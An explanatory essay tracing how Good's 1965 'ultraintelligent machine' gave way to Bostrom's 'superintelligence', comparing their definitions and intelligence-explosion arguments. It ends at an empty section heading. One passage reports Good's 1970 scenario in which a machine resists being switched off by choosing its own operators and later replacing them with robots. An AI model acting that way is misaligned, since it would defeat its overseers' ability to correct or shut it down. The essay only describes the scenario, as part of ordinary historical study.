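# From "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence": how the term changed between I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom

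## What Good and Bostrom each wrote

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms humans in practically every field. Most people who use the word today mean a machine. The more exact term for this is artificial superintelligence (ASI), since an enhanced human brain could in principle also be superintelligent. Two related terms describe less capable machines. Human-level AI is about as capable as a person in all areas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do the full range of human cognitive work, though definitions of it vary.

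The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and argued that building one would set off an "intelligence explosion", his name for the runaway growth that follows when machines design better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and reworded the definition in a 2014 book. People often say that Bostrom renamed the idea Good had described. Whether that is right depends on the exact wording of the texts and on what each man wanted his term for.

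### Good's 1965 paper

Good (1916–2009) earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Bostrom later described him as the chief statistician in Alan Turing's team there. After the war he worked with Turing again at Manchester, on computers and on Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a probability for a claim and revises it as evidence arrives. The codebreaking work produced a method for estimating the chance of meeting something not seen before. In his 1965 paper, Good treats the same problem as one of the main difficulties in understanding memory.

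Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) of an "explosion" that would come once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one. His later paper on the ultraintelligent machine grew out of talks he gave at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended one in May 1964. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, which has a 1965 copyright date, although some indexes list it under 1966.

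Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument follows at once and takes up only a few lines. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. (This is the definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
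4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are well reasoned. If people can build the machine, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including the machine itself. Step 4 needs more support, because each new generation might improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin, and growth would then level off. Good writes that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without ruling this out.

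An online collection of quotations from Good omits the condition in step 5. It ends the sentence at "need ever make", which makes his conditional claim unconditional. In the original, Good states the condition, then remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

Good answers two objections. In a science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, so the explosion does not require it to build a successor. The other objection is B. V. Bowden's, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good grants that a machine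 of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thinks it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He offers no calculation for the factor of two, but his reply shows that he thought the gap between ordinary and extraordinary machine intelligence was small.

Good expected the first machine to be hugely expensive, so he tried to put a value on it. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and jokingly suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added a serious qualification, "although the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent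 one when it becomes obsolete.

Good also comes closest in this passage to defending the paper's opening sentence, that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He says that the machines will create social problems but might also be able to solve them, along with those that "microbes and men" have created. He does not say which of these problems makes early construction a matter of survival.

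Good's definition, argument and valuation fill about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store meaning and memory, which Good hoped would help in designing the machine. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the cell assembly, a large group of neurons that fires together for roughly half a second and suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex while it fires. An assembly corresponds to something like a single conscious thought, often a word or a familiar phrase. Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group that stays active after its parent assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. Subassemblies that are still active help select the next assembly, and the more subassemblies two thoughts share, the more strongly they are associated.

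One of his examples is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If each digit had a single assembly, the digit just spoken could not alone determine the next one, because every digit has many different successors. But six digits in a row might be enough. For example, 415926 leads to 5. In Good's account, the fading subassemblies of the last six digits are all active at the same time, and together they determine the seventh.

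He treats recall as a statistical search, much like finding a document in a library from a few index terms. For a memory D and clues W₁ to Wₘ that bear on it independently, he writes Bayes' theorem as a sum:

log P(D | W₁ … Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

Here P(D) is the probability, before any clue, that D is the wanted memory, and I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which clue W raises or lowers that probability. Real clues overlap, so Good adds correction terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of clues. He suggests that the brain might hold the first term in the link between an assembly and a central control region, and the other terms in shared subassemblies. However, he slightly prefers a variant that measures how strongly one assembly tends to cause another to fire.

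Good treated meaning as a way of saving space. If the brain separately stored a hundred ways of stating each proposition, linking two propositions would take 10,000 connections, instead of the one needed if it stored only their meanings. Good concluded that, for the same reason, an ultraintelligent machine would need to work with meanings.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working at once and perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. People would teach it much as they teach a child, through reward and punishment. He guessed that reaching the intelligence of an ape would be most of the struggle, because he thought a baby's first grasp of the world was more remarkable than anything it learns later. His forecasts stopped at the first ultraintelligent machine, since such machines would design all the later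 ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

In his conclusions, which he labels as mainly his own opinions, Good judges it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His bet on neural networks has held up far better, since they are the basis of today's leading AI systems, though not in the form he sketched.

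### Bostrom's 1998 forecast

Bostrom's paper is dated 1997. He revised it in October 1998, the year it appeared in a futures-studies journal, and added postscripts until 2008. Good had written a few lines about the intelligence explosion and dozens of pages about the brain. Bostrom instead argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He opens the paper by defining superintelligence, so that readers know what he is forecasting.

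Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. He leaves open whether such an intellect is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. Both can do things that no individual can, but he says that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

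Bostrom begins his forecast with hardware. To predict when computers would match the brain's raw power, he needed a figure for the brain, and he used two estimates. The first multiplies about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, a hundred signals a second per synapse and some five bits per signal. The result is roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he regards as close to an upper limit because the brain seems to contain a great deal of redundancy. The second estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing was needed to imitate the retina, which engineers already knew how to do, and scaled up to the whole brain. He got 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousand times less than the first estimate.

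The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would keep doubling every twelve to eighteen months, in line with Moore's law. On that assumption, the best machines would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such hardware.

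Software was the weaker part of Bostrom's case. He proposed copying the brain's basic learning principles instead of hand-coding knowledge. To argue that those principles were simple enough to find, he cited evidence that the cortex is flexible. When researchers rerouted visual input to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area developed sensitivity to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom reasoned that if the cortex is this adaptable, most of its adult structure must come from experience and comparatively little from detailed genetic wiring, which leaves less for neuroscience to discover. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would know enough in about fifteen years, around 2012.

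Bostrom's argument up to this point concerns human-level AI. He then argues that superintelligence would follow soon after, for several reasons. AIs would help to build better AIs, which would help to build better ones still. Even without better software, faster chips would make the same AI think faster, producing what he calls weak superintelligence, meaning roughly human abilities at much higher speed. Funding would jump as the payoff became clear. Copying one AI's program or its network's connection strengths could also give other AIs a skill it had learned, without repeating the training.

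In a shorter section, Bostrom considers whether people would choose to build superintelligence. He expects commercial and military motives to drive development up to human level. Beyond that point he can imagine serious political resistance, since people might see superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the species. He calls it a "contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that it would obey humans or at least not harm them. He concludes that people will build superior artificial intellects if there is a way to guarantee this, and will probably build them even if there isn't.

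Bostrom used the postscripts to check his own forecast. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, past Moravec's figure and within the predicted window, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had always said that hardware alone would not be enough, so this did not refute him, but his argument now depended mostly on its software half. In the same postscript he introduced the upload, a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. On fast hardware an upload would count as a weak superintelligence, and improving its architecture might turn it into a strong one, better than a human mind as well as faster.

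In March 2008 Bostrom corrected a common reading of his 1998 paper, that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2033. He explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by that date without denying that someone could outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability at less than 50 percent.

### The three definitions

Bostrom (2014) returned to the subject in the book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press), where he redefined a superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The new definition omits the earlier comparison with "the best human brains" and the examples of creativity, wisdom and social skill.

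| Author and year | Term | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | A machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | An intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field"; the fields include "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence | An intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", across "virtually all domains of interest" |

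## Did Bostrom rename Good's idea?

The three definitions look like versions of one idea, and Bostrom's other writings strengthen the resemblance. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) called superintelligence "the last invention that humans will ever need to make", which is almost exactly Good's line. He also gave the same reason as Good, that superintelligences could carry on with science and technology more efficiently than people. He posted this entry on 4 August 1998 to the mailing list of the Extropians, a 1990s movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits.

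Bostrom (2009) came even closer to Good in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a question from the website Edge. He argued that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are, and Good had reasoned from his definition in the same way. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quoted Good's 1965 passage in full and suggested that Good was perhaps the first to set out the main points of the scenario. In an endnote, he described his own definition as very similar to Good's.

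Other writers have equated the two terms. In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry for AI alignment researchers that he edited with others, Yudkowsky writes that Good "originally used 'ultraintelligence' to denote the same concept". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane go further in a 2025 paper, writing that Bostrom substituted one term for the other.

"Good's term gave way to Bostrom's" could describe three histories. Bostrom may have known Good's term and decided to replace it. He may have borrowed Good's argument but found the word elsewhere. Or writers in general may have moved from one term to the other without anyone deciding to. The two ideas would be similar in all three cases, so we have to look at where Bostrom got his word and what he did with Good's.

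### A word from 1822

"Superintelligence" is much older than "ultraintelligent machine". Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, used the Oxford English Dictionary to trace the word to 1822, when it referred to God. From 1839 it could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and by about 1876 it had its modern sense of great intellectual power. One of the dictionary's examples, from 1916, is a mocking reference to the German people's belief in "their super-intelligence and their Kultur".

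Nerlich searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for uses about machines. The earliest article she found was a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, about a journalist who steers world events with the help of a self-aware AI. The next, from 1981, was about a coming debate on "creating superintelligence". Its writer expected that people would someday have to choose whether to build extremely intelligent machines. Some would see them as a threat to the survival of the species, and others as a natural step in human evolution. Bostrom's 1998 paper has a section on much the same choice.

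So Bostrom did not coin "superintelligence", and nobody needed Good's term to arrive at it. On Nerlich's evidence, Good named such a machine before "superintelligence" was applied to machines, since her first example about a machine comes twelve years after his paper. Earlier examples may well exist, because a single news database is a poor guide to science fiction, the likely place to find them.

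### The 1997 draft and the Extropians

An early draft of Bostrom's paper, labelled version 1.1 and dated 10 December 1997 (Bostrom 1997), already defines superintelligence almost word for word as he later published it. The draft also describes, in a parenthesis, the feedback loop of AIs building better AIs. Bostrom presents this as an ordinary observation and credits nobody. His references include Moravec, several neuroscientists and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, but not Good. He doesn't mention Good in the body of the longer published version either.

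The draft also contains a rival word, "artilect", de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect". Bostrom writes of teaching an artilect as one teaches a child, and of the danger that superior artilects might pose to the human species. He also reports de Garis's idea that the dispute over building such machines might end in a big war between "cosmists", who want to go on building them, and "terras", who do not. Bostrom removed both the word and the war from the published version, so the term he discarded in revision was de Garis's, not Good's.

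Bostrom also added a distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. In the published paper, he writes that a mind that is merely faster "has been called 'weak superintelligence'", which implies that other people were already using the expression. In the FAQ entry, he introduces the distinction with "sometimes a distinction is made" and explains that speeding up a dog's brain, however much, would not produce the equivalent of a human one.

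Both the distinction and the dog example appear five years earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones, and that nobody could foresee what would follow. He called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a higher kind "strong superhumanity". To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

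In his 1993 essay, Vinge mostly wrote of "superhuman intelligence", but he used "superintelligence" twice in the same passage, in the relevant sense and without defining it. One of those sentences begins "Most speculations about superintelligence", as if his readers would know the topic by that name. The essay was widely read by people interested in the subject, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that Bostrom introduced the term.

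Sometime between 1993 and 1998, "weak superhumanity" became "weak superintelligence", but the surviving texts do not show who made the change. The Extropians' list is an obvious place to look. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, writes that the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom and others later developed in public. The list opened in 1991, but its subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. A reader of the timeline found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, but the first five years of discussions remain private.

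Vinge's essay is also a likely route from Good to Bostrom, because it quotes Good's definition and argument in full, including the line about the last invention. If Bostrom took the dog example from Vinge, he had probably read Good's passage as well. He may instead have picked up both on the mailing list, where people may have repeated them without attribution. Either way, the FAQ entry's wording is so close to Good's that coincidence is a poor explanation. This is fairly strong evidence that Bostrom borrowed the argument and its most memorable line from Good, directly or indirectly, and took the word from elsewhere.

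The borrowed line omits Good's condition that the machine be docile. Bostrom raises the problem of control separately in the next paragraph of the FAQ entry, where the "big question" is how to make superintelligence benefit humans rather than harm them. He wanted economists, philosophers, science fiction writers, military strategists and legislators to work on it along with computer scientists.

Readers on the list soon attributed the definition to Bostrom. In a September 1998 discussion, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, one contributor quoted it from Bostrom's paper, and "SI" was already in use as an abbreviation.

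### Bostrom's references to Good

If Bostrom had meant to replace Good's term, he would probably have mentioned it and explained why he preferred his own. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he used Good's famous line again, a little more cautiously: superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". His ten references include Vinge's essay but not Good's paper. So by 2003 at the latest, Bostrom was citing a text that contained Good's definition, yet he still did not discuss Good's term. He did not name Good in the 2009 piece either, but this is weaker evidence because that piece was a three-page popular answer with no references.

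The 1997 draft supports a simpler explanation for this silence than renaming. Bostrom used a word that people around him were already using, and he had no particular reason to discuss an alternative from 1965. It is still possible that he kept Good's idea and dropped the old name.

In the first chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom explicitly replaces a different term, "singularity", which Vinge had popularised. He complains that people have used it in many different senses and that it has picked up "techno-utopian connotations", so he drops it "in favor of more precise terminology" and uses "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead. On the next page he quotes Good's passage, leaving "ultraintelligent machine" as it stands. He doesn't criticise Good's term or explain why he uses a different one.

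In the endnote on the definition, Bostrom first relates his wording to definitions in his own papers of 2003 and 2006, then compares it with one by the AI researcher Shane Legg, and finally with Good's. He describes Good as having defined nearly the same thing, and does not present his own term as a successor to Good's. None of these texts, from the 1997 draft to the 2014 book, supports the claim that Bostrom deliberately renamed Good's idea.

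### Two terms in use together

Good himself never switched terms. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he again predicted an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. Muehlhauser quotes a passage from that paper in which Good argues that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good still used the term in 1982, when he suggested building an ultra-intelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical one.

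Julius Lukasiewicz used Good's term in 1974, writing in *The Ignorance Explosion* that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. Both possibilities echo Good's paper. In the 1988 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote of "intelligent machines" and used neither "ultraintelligent machine" nor "superintelligence". Vinge used Good's term as well as his own, describing one proposal for keeping superhuman machines confined as "I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution".

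| Year | Writer | Word for the machine or mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine |
| 1970 | Good | Ultra-intelligent machine |
| 1974 | Lukasiewicz | Ultraintelligent machine |
| 1977 | Reviewer of *Michaelmas* | Superintelligence |
| 1981 | News article on a coming debate | Superintelligence |
| 1982 | Good | Ultra-intelligent machine |
| 1988 | Moravec | Intelligent machines |
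| 1993 | Vinge | Mostly superhuman intelligence; superintelligence twice; Good's term when discussing Good |
| 1997 | Bostrom, draft | Superintelligence; artilect |
| 1998 | Bostrom, FAQ entry | Superintelligence, weak and strong |
| 2003 | Bostrom, ethics paper | Superintelligence |
| 2008 | Legg | Super intelligence |
| 2009 | Bostrom, Edge answer | Superintelligence |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser | Superintelligence; Good's term in quotations |
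| 2014 | Bostrom, book | Superintelligence; Good's term in a quotation |

Both terms were available for at least sixteen years, from 1977 to 1993, and some writers used neither. This list is too short to show which was more common. Muehlhauser chose his quotations for their ideas, and Nerlich was looking for only one of the two words. She reports that, according to the dictionary's frequency chart, "superintelligence" was rare but became gradually more common between 1920 and 2010. Most of that period came before Bostrom had published anything, but the chart covers every sense of the word, not only the one about machines.

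The newer term was well established among researchers before Bostrom's book. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, called his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. According to the book chapter *Safe Superintelligence*, Legg measured intelligence by how well an agent reaches its goals across many kinds of environment, and asked what would count as a superintelligence on that measure.

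By 2012, late in the shift, Muehlhauser was using "superintelligence" in his own sentences and keeping Good's term for quotations. In his timeline, he quotes Good's 1982 reference to an "ultra-intelligent machine" under a heading about designing "superintelligence first", and he does the same with Good's 1970 paper. His usage is good evidence that the shift had happened among people who worked on AI risk. But he was reading Bostrom closely and refers several times to the forthcoming book, so his usage also suggests that Bostrom's earlier papers had helped the shift along. The change was gradual, and Bostrom was one of several people who contributed to it, probably an important one.

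### What survived of Good's vocabulary

Good's term "intelligence explosion" has lasted much better than his "ultraintelligent machine". In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann had already described a critical level of complexity above which machines that build other machines could become "explosive", each producing machines more capable than itself. Good applied the idea to intelligence and gave it its lasting name.

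Bostrom adopted Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" gradually. In the 1998 paper he wrote of a "positive feedback loop", and in 2003 of the "singularity hypothesis", citing Vinge. In 2009 he used "intelligence explosion" alongside it, presenting the explosion as the result of the process that the singularity hypothesis describes. In 2014 he kept Good's phrase but dropped "singularity". If he replaced any established term, it was "singularity", and he replaced it partly with Good's phrase.

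Good's term "intelligence explosion" stayed in use while "ultraintelligent machine" largely gave way to "superintelligence", plausibly because only the second term competed directly with it. An intelligence explosion is a process that might produce a superintelligence, so a writer can use both terms in one sentence. "Ultraintelligent machine" and "superintelligence" both name the outcome, so a writer has to choose between them.

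The word "machine" also made Good's phrase awkward for the people discussing the subject in the 1990s. As Bostrom explained in the FAQ entry, transhumanists tended to want to become superintelligences themselves, by gradually augmenting their brains or uploading their minds to computers.

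## Do the two terms mean the same thing?

The difference between the two terms mattered to the transhumanists of the 1990s because a person with an augmented brain could become a superintelligence but could hardly become an ultraintelligent machine. Most other writers have had no reason to distinguish them. Both terms describe something far above the cleverest people in nearly all kinds of thinking, and a machine that clearly meets one definition will usually meet the other. For example, either term would fit a computer that was much better than any human at physics, negotiation and the work of every other profession.

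Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defines a superintelligent machine with Good's own sentence, replacing "an ultraintelligent" with "[a superintelligent]". Fox, a physicist, needed the definition to study whether anyone could prove, for any arbitrary program, that it is moral or that it will not leak dangerous information. Fox restates the definition to say that a program is superintelligent if and only if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain, and the mathematics would be the same under either name.

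El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, are less consistent. They treat the two terms as synonyms when they claim that Bostrom substituted one for the other. But they also complain that writers use the terms interchangeably, and they define ultraintelligence as an AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own architecture, which places it a step above superintelligence. The caption to their diagram of the intelligence explosion implies a third reading, in which Good's machine starts out below human level and designs better machines that only later come to rival humans.

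Good's text does not support the second or third reading. His definition does not mention self-improvement, which he infers from the machine's skill at designing machines. A machine below human level could not meet the definition.

### Comparing the definitions clause by clause

The most obvious difference is that Good defines a machine, while Bostrom defines an intellect of any kind. One of Bostrom's examples in the FAQ entry is a human brain with extra circuitry. But Good didn't restrict the word "ultraintelligent" to machines as strictly as his definition suggests. After citing an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, he adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" He was probably joking, but the joke makes sense only if the word can describe an animal.

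The definitions also differ in the range of abilities they cover, so a machine could meet either one and fail the other. Good requires superiority in all intellectual activities, Bostrom only in practically every field. Read literally, Good's definition would exclude a machine that surpassed people at everything except writing limericks, while Bostrom's could include it. But Bostrom's fields include social skills and general wisdom, which Good may not have counted as intellectual activities. Good did expect the machine to handle ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also expected people to ask it for translations, fine prose and poetry. A machine could do all of this and still be bad at judging how another person feels, in which case it might meet Good's definition but fail Bostrom's.

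Good's 1965 definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition compare the machine with nearly the same people. Good's uses any man, however clever, and Bostrom's uses the best human brains. A machine that beats every person at everything must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best playwright at writing plays, and Bostrom's definition requires this field by field. Good's remark that the machine is "by definition" worth far more than Keynes confirms that he was thinking of outstanding individuals.

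Bostrom's 2014 wording is looser because it refers only to "humans". Read as a comparison with ordinary people, it would set a lower bar, but he probably did not intend that, since he called the definition very similar to Good's.

The definitions require the machine to be "far", "much" or "greatly" better, but none of them gives a number. Bostrom's 1998 paper comes closest. In it he imagines a human-level AI whose hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months. After the first doubling it thinks twice as fast, and after "a few more doublings" it is a weak superintelligence. If "a few" means three, it would then think sixteen times as fast as it did at the start.

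### Faster minds and better minds

Weak superintelligence fits awkwardly under Bostrom's own definition. He describes it as having about the same abilities as a human brain, so it is hard to see how it could also be much smarter than the best human brains, unless thinking faster is a way of being smarter, which it sometimes is. In the FAQ entry, Bostrom considers an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological brain, which would experience the world as slowed down by the same factor. It could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But speed would not give a mind ideas that it could not have at any speed, and Bostrom reports that some people believe a strong superintelligence could have such ideas. He warns that the line between weak and strong may not be clear-cut.

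In his 2014 book, Bostrom replaced the two kinds of superintelligence with three. A speed superintelligence, which is the old weak kind, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence, which is close to the old strong kind, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom also added a new kind, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds organised so well that together they vastly outperform any existing system in many very general domains.

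In 1998, Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects. By 2014 he had softened this position and treated such groups as collective intelligences that could in principle become superintelligent, although he thought they would have to improve enormously first.

Good did not divide ultraintelligence into kinds. He expected computers to be perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but he thought speed alone would probably not be enough. The machine would also need to do a vast number of things at once, as the brain does.

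### Which comes first, the machine or the explosion

A larger difference lies in the arguments in which the two men used their terms. The order of events is:

- Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine → intelligence explosion → still better machines
- Bostrom, 1998: human-level AI → feedback loop → superintelligence

Good's ultraintelligent machine starts the intelligence explosion, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence is the product of a feedback loop that begins with ordinary machine intelligence. Good could leave out that earlier stage because he expected ultraintelligence to cost only about twice as much as ordinary machine intelligence, a gap small enough to cross without a feedback loop.

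Neither definition includes the order, so the same machine can still meet both. But the order matters to anyone using the terms to think about timing. A reader of Good might watch for the first ultraintelligent machine as the sign that an explosion is about to begin. If Bostrom is right, the explosion would be well under way before that machine appeared.

Writers who treat the terms as synonyms easily miss this difference. In a chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) writes under 1965 that Good introduced an intelligence explosion in which an AI enhances itself repeatedly, "thus becoming" an ultraintelligent machine. This uses Good's term but follows Bostrom's order, in which the explosion produces the superior machine. Popular accounts of the singularity often make the same change, describing Good's model as a series of self-improvement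 cycles that ends in superintelligence.

The mistake is smaller than it looks, because Good had earlier described an explosion that starts from a less capable machine. In the 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the first machine is only "good enough" to design a better one. Muehlhauser puts this passage under a heading about "machine superintelligence", a term that fits the machines the explosion produces better than the one that starts it. He also describes Good's explosion as a route from AGI to a machine takeover. This fits the 1959 version, but in 1965 Good started from a far more capable machine.

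The higher starting point made the first part of the argument safer. A machine that surpasses everyone in all intellectual activities must surpass them at design, whereas it may be unclear whether a "good enough" machine can improve on its designers' work.

### One machine against a team

Even so, Good's inference has a gap, because he compares the machine with one person at a time, and one person rarely builds an advanced machine alone. In a note to his 1998 paper, Bostrom mentions that a new chip took about 400 engineers to produce. A machine might far surpass each of those engineers and still achieve less than all 400 working together, in which case its builders would remain the better designers.

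The gap is fairly easy to narrow. The machine might be fast enough to do the whole team's work, or its owners might run many copies, though Good expected the first machine to be so expensive that they might have to delay making copies. More simply, the machine could join the team that built it, and the stronger team should then be able to design something better. This is a weaker conclusion than Good's, because people would still be part of the process and could limit its pace.

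Later versions of the argument often refer directly to the skill that matters, which is designing AI. A 2012 version by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, starts from an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Good's gap disappears if "human" here means humanity as a whole, with all its research teams, because such a machine could take over their work, but it remains if "human" means a single designer.

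Bostrom separated these two comparisons in his 2014 book, using the ability of an individual human as one baseline and the combined ability of all humanity as another. He kept the phrase "strong superintelligence" but redefined it as a system vastly beyond humanity's combined ability. He also described a crossover point, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The crossover marks the start of a self-sustaining process better than either man's definition does, because it depends on how much of the improvement work the machine is doing.

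### The skills that feed the explosion

Both definitions also cover many abilities that have little to do with designing AI. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) makes this point about Bostrom's 2014 definition, which covers virtually all domains of interest. According to Benthall, only the domains that help to increase intelligence matter to an intelligence explosion. If a machine were a brilliant AI researcher, for example, being bad at poetry would not slow the explosion. The same objection applies to Good's definition, which covers all intellectual activities.

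Benthall then used Bostrom's own model to argue that skill at self-improvement might not be enough. In the model, the rate at which a system's intelligence I grows equals the effort going into improving it, O, divided by its resistance to improvement, R:

dI/dt = O / R

Suppose that effort rises with intelligence, so that O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution, b is outside researchers' contribution, and both a and b are positive. If resistance R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is an explosion. But the easiest improvements may come first. Resistance then also rises with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, with c and d positive. As I becomes large, the growth rate approaches the constant a/c, so intelligence keeps rising, but eventually in nearly a straight line.

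A higher starting level of intelligence does not change this long-run result, so a first machine far above people, like Good's, does not guarantee an explosion.

Benthall thinks resistance is high for at least one essential skill, prediction. A program cannot improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it needs new data to learn more about the world. These are good reasons to doubt that a program could improve indefinitely just by rewriting its own code, but weaker reasons to expect it to stop near human level, since the limits could be much higher. They also do not rule out the process Good had in mind, in which the machine acquires new equipment.

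### Five test cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The table applies Good's 1965 definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition to five of them.

| Case | Ultraintelligent machine? | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain | Probably, if the original person was brilliant | Yes, a weak one |
| A biologically enhanced human, far above everyone else in practically every field | No, because a human is not a machine | Yes |
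| The scientific community | No, because it is not a machine | No, because it is not an intellect |
| A machine supreme in science but poor at social skills | Yes, unless social skills are intellectual activities | No |
| The leading AI models of late 2026 | No | No |

Good would probably have accepted that an upload is a machine. He considered simulating "all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man" with artificial neurons, which would cost about a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars each. Whether an upload far surpasses any person is harder to settle. There is a strong case that a copy of Keynes running a thousand times faster would, but a copy of an average person at the same speed might get through an enormous amount of work without ever producing an idea as good as one of Keynes's.

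The two definitions differ most clearly on enhanced humans. Under Good's, an enhanced person is still a person, "however clever", so each successful enhancement would raise the standard that a machine has to beat.

The scientific community fails both tests for different reasons. It also fails Bostrom's 2014 test for a collective superintelligence, because such a system must vastly outperform every existing system, and the scientific community is one of them.

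The brilliant but socially inept machine fails Bostrom's 1998 definition, which includes social skills among the fields where a superintelligence must surpass humans. It might meet his 2014 definition, since "virtually all" allows for a few weaknesses. It could still start the intelligence explosion Good described, because designing better machines takes scientific and engineering ability.

The AI models of late 2026 meet neither definition. They have proved famous theorems but remain unreliable at much more ordinary work, including research tasks that a person could finish in a few hours. A machine far better than any engineer would do these tasks easily.

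AI systems already do some of the work of developing AI. AI can therefore help to design AI well before it is ultraintelligent or superintelligent, and even before it reaches human level, where the feedback loop Bostrom described in 1998 begins. Good expected such a period. He wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working in very close partnership would perhaps do the best intellectual work.

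## Did the new word change the discussion of AI risk?

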